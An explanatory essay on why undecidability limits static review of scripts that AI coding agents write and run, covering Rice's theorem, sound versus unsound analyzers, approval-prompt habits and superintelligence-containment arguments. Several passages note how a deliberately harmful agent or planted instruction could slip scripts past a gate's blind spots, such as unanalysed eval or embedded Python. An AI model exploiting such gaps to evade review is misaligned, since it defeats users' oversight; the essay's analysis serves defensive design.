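# Undecidability and the limits of static analysis of agent-written programs

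## What is being asked when an agent's script is reviewed before it runs?

Static analysis means working out what a program will do by examining it before it runs. Programmers have long used it to find bugs and security holes, but it has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem show that nearly every question about a program's behaviour is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. This limit now matters in practice because AI agents do much of their work by writing short programs and running them on a user's own machine, and a person or tool has to decide whether each program may run.

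### Acting by writing code

An agent of this kind is a language model in a loop. The model produces an action, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for it to produce the next action. In a typed tool call, the model fills in the arguments of a ready-made function, such as one that deletes a file, and the harness calls that function once. The model can instead write a program, usually in Python or in the language of the shell, the interpreter that runs typed commands. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) traces this idea to CodeAct, a 2024 system in which code did better than typed calls on tasks that needed several tools. Such a program can call tools, keep intermediate results and, as *RubricRefine* (2026) points out, branch on values it encounters as it runs. A *script* here is a program that an agent writes to carry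 out a task and that a reviewer checks before it runs.

About 46% of the almost two million tool calls in *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded in public code repositories, went to the shell. Many of those calls only list a directory or print a file, but agents also write longer commands, and they seem to work better when they can. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models office tasks with different sets of tools. With only a shell, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher in a simulated software company than with typed tools, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on banking, consulting and legal work. The median shell call had two lines in the first setting and twelve in the second. Keywords for loops or branches appeared in 28% of calls in the first setting and 68% in the second, where most of the keywords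 were in Python programs embedded in the shell command.

A reviewer can read a whole script before it changes any files. This usually isn't possible with a string of typed calls, because the model chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, models the script as a written plan that an assistant hands to a gatekeeper, who may study it for as long as it takes. However, one approval covers the entire script, including branches that depend on data nobody has looked at yet. In its guide to programs that call tools, OpenAI advises developers to go back to direct calls for writes and for actions that need approval, so that it stays clear what the user has authorized.

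### How people approve actions now

A *gate* is the tool, model or person that decides whether a script or action may go ahead. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gate is the user. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the user gets a prompt before any shell command outside a built-in read-only set. The example prompt in the documentation contains a short description, the command and a few options, one of which also approves later commands that fit the pattern `npm test *`. It doesn't list the affected files, and the harness may not have such a list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a shell tool that doesn't track which files a command touched. The description includes advice to run `git status` afterwards, which lists changed files in a code repository but wouldn't show an upload.

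Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common safeguard was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% used. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for reaching the internet or outside services (36%). Even among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who weren't (70% against 43%).

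These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers at large, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this figure is ambiguous for the same reason, since most of those prompts are probably for routine commands. The number of actions must also play a part. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded the daily work of 43 developers and found an average of about 11 tool calls per request, though the median was 2, so a few long jobs account for most of the calls.

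Survey respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed in a file, were less inclined to approve four of the seven action types without a close look. Wu and colleagues suspect that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch, though whether anyone can compute that preview depends on the script. Other evidence suggests that people would use such a preview. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people based permission decisions on an action's scope and risk and on whether it fitted the task, but that much of what agents did behind the scenes remained unclear to them.

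### The log script

Consider a script that cleans up after a build and sends the logs to a server:

1. Delete `build/cache.tmp`.
2. Compress every file matching `logs/*.log` into `archive/`.
3. Read a host name from `config.json` and upload the archive to that host.
4. Repeat the upload until the server answers 200 (the code for success on the web).

Line 1 is easy because its path is fixed. A reviewer can copy the file's name from the text and needs to add only the directory where the script starts.

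Line 2 gives a pattern in which the asterisk stands for any run of characters in a file name. The script shows what the names look like and where the files are, but the files that match depend on what `logs/` contains when the line runs. There might be two on one machine, four hundred on another, and none on a third.

Line 3 doesn't give the reviewer even a pattern, because the host's name is in a data file, not in the script. Changing the name in that file sends the archive to a different host without changing the script.

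The concern with line 4 is whether the script ever finishes. The job takes a second if the server returns 200 on the first attempt, but the uploads go on forever if the server is down for good. Nothing on the user's machine determines which will happen.

An *effect* is something a script does to the world outside its own memory, so deleting `build/cache.tmp` counts but holding the host name in a variable doesn't. Reading a file doesn't change the disk, but it makes sense to count reads too because reviewers worry about reads of secrets. A run's *trace* is the list of its effects in order. On a machine with two logs, the log script might delete `build/cache.tmp`, read `logs/app.log` and `logs/error.log`, write `archive/logs.zip`, read `config.json`, and contact `logs.example.com` twice. If the server is dead, the trace begins the same way but never ends.

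A *syntactic property* is a property of a script's text, such as the log script containing the string `build/cache.tmp`. A *semantic property* is a property of what a script does, such as the log script deleting `build/cache.tmp`, so scripts that behave alike either all have it or all lack it. If the agent rewrites line 1 to join the path from `build/ca` and `che.tmp`, the script behaves exactly as before, but a search for the file's name finds nothing. The search might also find the name in a comment, which does nothing when the script runs. Pérez-Acle defines the rules a gatekeeper must apply as semantic, meaning that they depend only on what an observer can see a program do. A saved approval for `npm test *`, by contrast, is a test of the text.

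A property is *decidable* for a class of scripts if some procedure always stops and gives the right yes or no for every script in the class. Whether the text contains `build/cache.tmp` is decidable for all scripts, because a search always reaches the last character. A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually answers yes for exactly the scripts that have it, but may run forever on the others. Stopping is an example. Suppose a program stands in for the server, so that its replies follow fixed rules, and we run the log script and wait. If line 4 ends, the answer is yes. If it doesn't, even ten thousand failed uploads don't show whether the next one will succeed. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which proves something only when it rings. Both terms apply to classes of scripts, so a reviewer may settle any of these questions for the log script without having a method that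 works on the next one.

A *static analyzer* is a tool that checks a script before anyone runs it for real, and the tool must always finish. Given the log script, it might report that line 1 deletes `build/cache.tmp`, that line 2 reads files of the form `logs/*.log` and writes under `archive/`, that line 3 contacts an unknown host, and that line 4 may not end. It can't run line 4 and wait for it to end, because it might wait forever.

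### Three readings of "which files does it touch?"

An analyzer's report on line 2 and a list of two actual log files can both be correct because they describe different sets of files. Write *F*(*s*, *e*) for the set of files that script *s* touches when it runs in environment *e*. The environment includes everything outside the script that could affect the run, such as the contents of directories, the data in `config.json` and the server's replies. The files the script *may* touch are the union of *F*(*s*, *e*) over all environments, and the files it *must* touch are the intersection. The files it *will* touch in this run are *F*(*s*, *e*₀), where *e*₀ is the environment on this machine at this moment. The must set is a subset of the will set, which is a subset of the may set. The same definitions work for hosts.

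| Reading | Files | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| May touch, on some input | `build/cache.tmp`, `config.json`, anything that fits `logs/*.log`, files in `archive/` | any host |
| Must touch, on every input | `build/cache.tmp` and `config.json`, provided they always exist | none |
| Will touch, in this run on this machine | `build/cache.tmp`, `config.json`, `logs/app.log`, `logs/error.log`, `archive/logs.zip` | `logs.example.com` |

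If a password file is not in the may set, no run of the script will touch that file, so a reviewer can rule out that risk. If the file is in the must set, the script touches it on every input, and the reviewer should refuse the script whatever the circumstances. The must set also helps the reviewer judge whether the script does its job.

The may reading is natural for software that many people install, because such a program runs for years on machines its reviewer never sees, with inputs from strangers. An agent's script often runs only once, shortly after the review, in a directory that already exists. On the may reading, line 3 can contact any host on the internet. This is true but of little use, because every script that takes its destination from an unrestricted data file gets the same verdict, and a user who sees it all day will stop reading it. On the this-run reading, the reviewer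 opens `config.json`, finds `logs.example.com` and can judge whether the logs belong there. The reviewer can check line 2 in the same way by listing the contents of `logs/`.

This works only if the data don't change between the review and the run. Another process may rewrite `config.json` before the upload, or the application may start a new log file at midnight, and then the actual run differs from the one the reviewer approved. An earlier line of a script can also change what a later line reads. And the server's future replies aren't on the machine, so even on the narrowest reading the reviewer can't determine the number of uploads in line 4.

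An approval can also outlast the run it was meant for. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the saved rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. Suppose the agent keeps the log script in a file, and the user checks today's `config.json`, then saves such a rule for the command that runs the script. Next month the same command may send the logs to a different host without a prompt.

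## Why can no procedure judge every script correctly?

Some of the uncertainty about the log script comes from missing information, since nobody can know at review time what the server will return. Undecidability sets a different kind of limit, which remains even if the reviewer has the whole script, all the data it will read, and unlimited time.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose someone had a procedure for this: a function `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, returning True if the program with text `p` stops on input `x` and False if it doesn't. They could then write another program:

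```python
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

This program takes a program's text as input, calls `halts` to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Let C be the complete text of the new program, including the code of `halts`, and run the program on C. If `halts(C, C)` returns True, the program enters the endless loop, so True was wrong. If it returns False, the program stops at once, so False was wrong. Since `halts` must return one or the other, it is wrong about at least one program, and the supposed procedure doesn't exist.

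The argument works whatever the code of `halts` looks like. Suppose `halts` searches for the words `while True` and returns False if it finds them. C contains those words, so `halts` returns False, but C then stops. Adding an exception for C's text to `halts` doesn't fix this, because C includes the code of `halts`. The exception changes C too, and the new `halts` is wrong about the new C.

The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a version of the proof only a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) find the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Many textbooks credit the theorem to Turing's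 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Printing is an effect, so this result is closer to what a reviewer of scripts wants to know.

The proof is not in doubt. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer program check the proof for the case of programs written in Pure LISP, a small language.

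A reviewer can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can identify every program that runs forever. If one could, the reviewer could alternate between steps of that procedure and steps of the program until either the procedure confirmed that the program runs forever or the program stopped. One of these would have to happen, so the reviewer could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

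Some endless runs are still easy to recognize. As Hamkins and Nenu note, an observer can spot a repeating loop, because a program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same steps. Line 4 of the log script would loop this way if a simulated server always gave the same error and the script kept no count of its attempts. The difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating a state, such as one that searches through larger and larger numbers.

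### Rice's theorem

A program that takes a number and returns a number computes a function. The program may run forever on some inputs, leaving the function undefined there, so mathematicians call the function *partial*. Let *P* be any set of computable partial functions except the empty set and the set of all of them. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes is in *P*.

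The two exceptions are trivial, since the answer is always no for the first and always yes for the second. Every other property of the function a program computes is undecidable. The lecture notes *Rice's theorem* give two examples: whether the function returns 0 on input 0, and whether it returns something on every input.

The proof is a *reduction*: it shows how anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the halting problem. Suppose a procedure D decides whether a program's function is in *P*. Consider the empty function, which a program computes if it runs forever on every input. We can assume that the empty function is not in *P*. (If it is, use the set of functions outside *P* instead, which D also decides once we swap its answers.) Since *P* isn't empty, there is some program B whose function is in *P*. Now take any program M and any input *w*, and write a program T that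 does the following on input *n*:

1. Simulate M on *w* and discard the result.
2. Run B on *n* and return what it returns.

If M stops on *w*, then T always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as B, which is in *P*. If M never stops on *w*, then T never gets past step 1 and computes the empty function, which isn't in *P*. We could therefore use D's answer about T to determine whether M stops on *w*. We would only have to write T's text and give it to D, not run T, so the method would finish even when T wouldn't. This works for every M and *w*, so D would solve the halting problem, and therefore D can't exist.

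### From functions to files

Nothing in this theorem is about files. If one script returns 0 and another deletes the user's photographs and then returns 0, both compute the same function. Deleting the photographs is therefore not a property of the function, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands. The proof carries over easily, though. For any program M and input *w*, consider this script:

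1. Simulate M on *w* in memory.
2. Write to `notes.txt`.

The simulation touches no files, so the script touches `notes.txt` exactly when M stops on *w*. A procedure that could tell, for every script, whether it touches `notes.txt` would solve the halting problem. The same argument covers hosts if step 2 is "contact `logs.example.com`". It requires only that the language can express a simulator for arbitrary programs, as Python can, and that time and memory have no fixed limit.

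The script reads no data, so it behaves the same way in every environment. What it may touch, must touch and will touch in this run are therefore the same, and inspecting every file on the machine wouldn't help the reviewer.

Pérez-Acle proves a general version for any rule about behaviour that some programs obey and others break. Behaviour here means a program's actions and answers, but not its internal steps or timing. The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible. For any program Q that gets the opposite verdict from the silent one, one can write a script that simulates M on *w* with no visible effect and then behaves like Q. The script behaves like the silent program if M never stops, and like Q if M stops. A procedure that could confirm every program with the silent program's verdict could therefore confirm every case where M never stops, which is impossible.

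The silent program complies with the rule "never touch `notes.txt`", so no method can confirm compliance for every compliant script. A reviewer can still confirm any violation by running the script and waiting.

Rules about secrets are harder still. Suppose a script has access to a secret bit, and the rule is that its uploads must be the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. One of Pérez-Acle's scripts simulates M on *w* and then uploads the bit, so it complies exactly when M never stops. Another uploads a 0 immediately if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it uploads the 0 only after simulating M on *w*. That script breaks the rule exactly when M never stops, because then it uploads a 0 in one case and nothing in the other. With this rule, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable.

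### The same argument about harm

The `notes.txt` script is a variant of an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) considered a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) that would decide whether running program *R* on data *D* harms humans. They described a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine on some input and then runs a routine that harms humans. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with no connection to the outside world, so the first part can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when the Turing machine stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle credits this paper for his construction.

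Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligent machines by assuming that such a machine can run any program. They conclude that no single algorithm can decide in every case whether the machine should be allowed to act. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond that conclusion.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones and can write them to be easy to check. They could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Roman Yampolskiy is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but he also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".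 The original paper doesn't really dispute this, since it states that the halting result doesn't make every program unpredictable.

CSER's reply is convincing for a designer who controls the code. It is less convincing for a gate that checks an agent's scripts, because the gate has to judge code that the agent wrote, in a language that can express any computation. The gate can still approve scripts that are written to be checkable if it can refuse the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice the best one can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding what is harmful. A gate could make all of those errors refusals of harmless scripts.

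### A script that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

The scripts so far contain an unspecified program M, which may make them seem artificial. Pérez-Acle gives an example with nothing unspecified. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 8 = 3 + 5. The following script looks for an exception and deletes a file if it finds one:

```python
import os
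n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
os.remove("notes.txt")
```

The function `is_sum_of_two_primes` can try every pair of smaller numbers, so each check finishes. A reviewer can understand every line of this script, but it deletes `notes.txt` if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

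Pérez-Acle ran a script of this kind, with a generic forbidden action in place of the deletion, under step limits of 10, 100 and so on up to a million. It passed every test, and in the longest it checked all even numbers up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he ran a similar script based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

A long record of passed tests can also be misleading. The formula li(*x*) estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page, the estimate is never below the true count for any *x* up to 10¹⁹, but there is a proof that it falls below the true count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A script that searches for the first such *x* and deletes a file when it finds it would eventually delete the file if it ran for long enough, but it would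 pass any test that anyone could carry out because no real computer would get that far.

A reviewer can reject the Goldbach script without doing any mathematics, because a job that cleans up after a build has no reason to look for primes. That decision is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the script deletes the file.

### What the theorems don't imply

The term "undecidable" applies only to classes of scripts, so the Goldbach script itself is not undecidable. For a single script, one procedure can just print "yes" and another can just print "no". Both always finish, and one of them is right about `notes.txt`, though nobody knows which. CSER draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

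We may also learn the answer for a particular script later. Take the weaker claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved this claim and that the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. So we now know that a script that searches for an exception to the weaker claim will never delete anything. This was already true before September 2026, but no reviewer could have known it. The same applies to a script that searches for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis, a much more famous conjecture about primes. We now know that this search will fail too, because the Lean community confirmed a proof in November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann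 Hypothesis Proof*.

Every checker has scripts it can't judge correctly, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a script. Suppose a checker approves scripts on finite evidence and never approves one that deletes `notes.txt`. The constructed script searches for evidence that would make the checker approve this very script, and deletes the file if it finds any. (A standard theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own text.) If such evidence existed, the script would find it and delete the file, so the checker would have approved a script that deletes `notes.txt`, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore no such evidence exists, and the script searches forever without doing any harm. We can see that it's harmless, but the checker can never approve it.

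These scripts can be short. For four simple checkers, Pérez-Acle built scripts that each consisted of the checker's own code (at most 409 characters) and a wrapper of under 950 characters. Adding such a script to a list of exceptions produces a new checker, which has a problem script of its own. No finite list of exceptions is enough. If a checker failed to approve only finitely many harmless scripts, combining it with a list of those scripts would confirm every harmless script, which no procedure can do.

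Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a script's text. Alfonseca and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and CSER words it almost as broadly. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that it leaves out structural properties, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. Some facts about how a program runs are decidable too. To find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, one can run it for a thousand steps. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

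The theorems do not imply that most scripts are hard to judge, because a single script that a procedure gets wrong is enough to refute the claim that the procedure is always right. To see how common the hard cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a very simple computer. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, and those usually did so within the first few steps. Among the longest programs, running each for 8 steps missed 30.2% of those that performed the operation. Across the whole sample, running each program for 64 steps missed only two, and 128 steps missed none.

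These figures probably understate the problem, because they leave out programs that his methods couldn't classify, which would include any really hard ones. Random instructions also have little in common with a script that an agent writes for a purpose. Still, the general picture fits ordinary experience with software. CSER argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. An honest agent has no reason to make that effort, but an agent trying to get a harmful script past the gate does, and so does an attacker who has planted instructions for the agent to follow.

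### Do the theorems apply to human reviewers?

The theorems are about procedures that a computer could carry out. A language model is a program, so they apply to it. Random choices in its output don't help, because, as Pérez-Acle notes, a randomized judge that was right at least two thirds of the time about every script could be turned into a deterministic judge that was always right, which the theorems rule out. The theorems also apply to a person who works through a fixed checklist. It's less clear whether they apply to a person who is free to think.

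One argument that these limits also apply to human reviewers is that the brain is a physical system, and nobody has found a physical process that a computer couldn't in principle simulate. If that holds for brains, then some procedure would reproduce a reviewer's verdicts, so there are scripts that the reviewer would misjudge or never reach a verdict on. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". This means that people can do whatever a computer can, given enough time and paper, but it leaves open whether they can do more.

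The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do more than any procedure, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can't prove some true statement. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human reasoning can't be equivalent to any such system. Most logicians have not accepted the argument. The usual objection is that Gödel's result guarantees the statement's truth only if the system is consistent, and people don't know that their own reasoning is consistent.

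A more modest reason to doubt that the limit applies to people is that mathematicians invent new methods and adopt new assumptions. They might eventually settle each individual script without ever having one procedure that settles them all, and the theorems don't exclude this. But neither this possibility nor Lucas's argument helps a reviewer judge the script at hand. After nearly three centuries of work on Goldbach's conjecture, no human reviewer can say whether the script above will delete `notes.txt`.

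## What does an analyzer give up in order to always give an answer?

A reviewer can refuse the Goldbach script without knowing whether it would ever delete `notes.txt`. Static analyzers also give a verdict on every script, even when they can't determine what it would do, so some of their verdicts are wrong. An analyzer's designers can choose which kind of mistake it makes.

An analyzer checks scripts for some property, such as never touching `notes.txt`, and passes or rejects each one. It is *sound* if every script it passes has the property, and *complete* if it passes every script that has the property.

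| | Script has the property | Script lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer passes it | correct | missed violation (impossible if sound) |
| Analyzer rejects it | false alarm (impossible if complete) | correct |

Either quality is easy to get alone. As Meyer points out in *Soundness and completeness*, a tool that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. But an analyzer that always stops can't be both for a property like this one. If it were, it would correctly decide for every script whether it touches `notes.txt`, which no procedure can do.

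Letting the analyzer run forever on some scripts wouldn't help either, because, as Pérez-Acle showed, compliance with this rule isn't even confirmable.

### Two meanings of "sound"

People who write about bug-finding tools often use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. A tool is sound if its reports are always true, but different tools report different things. A verifier reports that a program has no bugs, so a sound verifier misses none. A bug finder reports that a program has a bug, so in this usage a sound bug finder raises no false alarms. As Smaragdakis put it, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". In a talk, Smaragdakis (2016) noted that in static analysis "sound" usually means catching all bugs, while in dynamic analysis, which examines programs as they run, it usually means warning only of true bugs.

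Even people who study bug finders don't agree on what "sound" and "complete" mean. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues) defines soundness as detecting all possible errors of a certain class, which agrees with the table above. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) does the reverse, calling a filter complete if it catches all violations and sound if it has no false positives. Anyone who buys a "sound" analyzer for a gate should therefore ask whether that means no missed violations or no false positives.

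### Over-approximation

A sound analyzer that always stops usually computes an *over-approximation*, a set of possible effects that contains every real one and perhaps others. If the policy allows everything in this set, the analyzer can safely pass the script, because the set includes everything the script can really do.

For the log script, the analyzer might replace the actual paths and hosts with patterns:

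| Line | Effects the analyzer records |
|---|---|
| 1 | delete `build/cache.tmp` |
| 2 | read `logs/*.log`, write `archive/*` |
| 3 | read `config.json`, contact any host |
| 4 | contact any host, any number of times |

The entry for line 4 shows why the analysis finishes even if the script doesn't. The analyzer records that there may be any number of uploads instead of following them one by one. Similarly, it includes the effects of both sides of a branch instead of working out which side will run.

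Suppose the policy forbids reading `logs/audit.log`. That name matches the pattern `logs/*.log`, so the analyzer rejects the script. The rejection is correct if the policy covers every machine the script might run on, because some machine may have that file, but it is a false alarm if the policy covers only the coming run and `logs/` contains just `app.log` and `error.log`.

Now suppose the agent changes line 2 to skip any file called `audit.log`. The script then complies with the policy on every machine, but an analyzer that keeps only the pattern still rejects it. The false alarm occurs because the analyzer drops the exception and records every name that matches `logs/*.log`. A better analyzer could track exceptions and pass this script.

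But such improvements never remove all the false alarms. In the Goldbach script, the command that deletes `notes.txt` comes after a loop, so unless the analyzer can show that the loop never ends, it has to treat the deletion as possible and reject the script. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this is a false alarm, and the analyzer would need a proof of the conjecture to avoid it.

### What false alarms cost

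Suppose an agent submits 10,000 scripts, of which 1% are harmful. A sound analyzer rejects all 100 harmful scripts. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, that adds 495 rejections, so 83% of the 595 rejected scripts are harmless. Mistakes outnumber correct rejections even at a 5% error rate because there are 99 harmless scripts for every harmful one. If only 10 of the scripts were harmful, about 98% of the rejections would be mistakes.

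Compare an unsound tool that misses 20% of the harmful scripts but wrongly rejects only 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Sound analyzer | Unsound tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scripts rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Harmful scripts passed | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless scripts rejected | 495 | 99 |
| Harmless scripts passed | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Harmless share of rejections | 83% | 55% |

A reviewer who reads every rejected script has 179 to read with the unsound tool, less than a third as many as with the sound one. However, the unsound tool also lets 20 harmful scripts run unreviewed. That may be acceptable if the worst they can do is fill up a disk, but not if they can publish customer records.

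The comparison also assumes that the harmful scripts are accidents. An attacker who learns what the unsound tool overlooks can write every script to exploit that, and the tool may then miss nearly all of them instead of 20%.

Meyer considers missed errors more damaging than false alarms, but he also warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people lose patience with a tool that buries useful warnings among irrelevant ones. This can make a gate unsound even when its analyzer is sound. If the person who receives the 595 rejected scripts approves nearly all of them out of habit, some of the 100 harmful ones will run.

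### Unsound on purpose

Most practical analyzers miss some violations by design. In the 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that didn't make deliberately unsound choices. They called the usual compromise *soundy*. A soundy analyzer over-approximates most of a programming language but ignores some possible behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult.

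One such feature is `eval`, a function that runs text as code. A sound analyzer that can't work out the text has to assume that `eval` might do anything, while a soundy analyzer may assume that it does nothing. This is a large omission, since very few JavaScript programs above a certain size do without `eval`, according to *In Defense of Soundiness*. But the sound assumption often makes the results too imprecise to be useful, and the analyzer may also have to track more possible behaviours than it can compute in reasonable time. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) adds that designers give up soundness to save programmers from writing annotations for the tool.

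This makes sense for a programmer who wants help finding bugs, because any real bug the tool finds is a gain, but it is much more dangerous in a gate. Agents' shell commands often contain a whole Python program as quoted text, as Mak and colleagues found with office tasks. If a shell command analyzer assumes that such a program does nothing, it will pass the command no matter what the Python code deletes.

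A gate can still use a soundy analyzer if it refuses every script that contains a feature the analyzer ignores. Smaragdakis notes that proofs of soundness usually cover a limited language, and this gate would restrict scripts to that language. But the gate would have to recognize those features however they are written, which is hard in Python because a script can build a function's name from pieces.

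### Measured error rates

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, tested two popular security analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 1,080 code samples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each sample answered a task associated with one security weakness. Human reviewers checked each sample for that weakness and found it in 39% of them. *Recall* is the share of these vulnerable samples that a tool flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged samples that were vulnerable.

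| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable samples, and a third of its alarms were false. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Counting only samples that both tools flagged gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Going by the recall figures, a gate that rejected every sample either tool flagged would catch about 58% of the vulnerable ones.

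CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). When the researchers inspected 40 generated programs by hand, they disagreed with the tool on only three: one false alarm and two misses. The sample is small, and the rules probably suited the test programs unusually well, because 12 of the 41 came from earlier benchmarks for secure code.

Neither study gives an error rate for a gate. Both are about vulnerabilities, which an outsider might exploit later, and a script with no vulnerabilities can still delete the wrong files. But they show that you can tell little about what a tool misses from its reputation or overall pass rate.

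Published evaluations often don't help much either. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 security analyzers from papers published up to the end of 2024. They found that the evaluations relied on small custom benchmarks, and that many tools came without any account of their limitations, which the soundiness manifesto had asked researchers to disclose.

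### MISRA C

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for programming cars and other safety-critical machines in the language C. Carmakers and their suppliers first published it in 1998, and the current edition is from 2025, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. It labels each rule as decidable, meaning that a tool can check it exactly, or undecidable. In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) counted 158 rules in an amended version of the 2012 edition, of which 37 were undecidable.

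As a rule of thumb, a coding rule is decidable if it depends only on things like names, types and syntax, which are fixed before the program runs. It is almost certainly undecidable if it depends on the values variables take during a run or on whether a run reaches a certain point. Embedded Computing Design's *Does automated enforcement in static analysis provide all you need?* (2015) gives an example of each. A ban on the directive `#undef` is decidable because a tool can find every occurrence of it, but a ban on code that no run can reach is undecidable.

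Some of the decidable rules cover things that a script reviewer cares about. AdaCore's *MISRA C* lists as decidable a ban on C's standard input and output functions and a ban on `system`, which passes a command to the shell. No tool can always determine which files a C program will open, but a tool can determine whether the program uses any of the standard functions for opening files. The ban is checkable because it is much stricter than a reviewer would like.

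A tool that checks an undecidable rule needs a third answer, "don't know", for some programs. Bagnara and colleagues complain that several tools answer only yes or no. If such a tool gives no warning in doubtful cases, it misses violations, which in their view makes it unsuitable for safety or security work. If it warns in every doubtful case, it produces false alarms.

They prefer to replace undecidable rules with stricter ones where this isn't too much trouble for programmers. They list possible replacements, most of them decidable, for 25 of the 37 undecidable rules. One of these rules forbids reading certain variables before they have a value. A stricter version requires the programmer to give each of these variables a value on the line that declares it. Some correct programs break the stricter version, but the programmer can see why and fix them by adding a few characters.

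An over-approximating analyzer also rejects some correct programs, but its users may not be able to predict which ones. With a simple syntactic rule, the author knows in advance what will pass. Such a rule could suit agents well, because an agent can read it before writing a script and can rewrite a rejected script with little effort.

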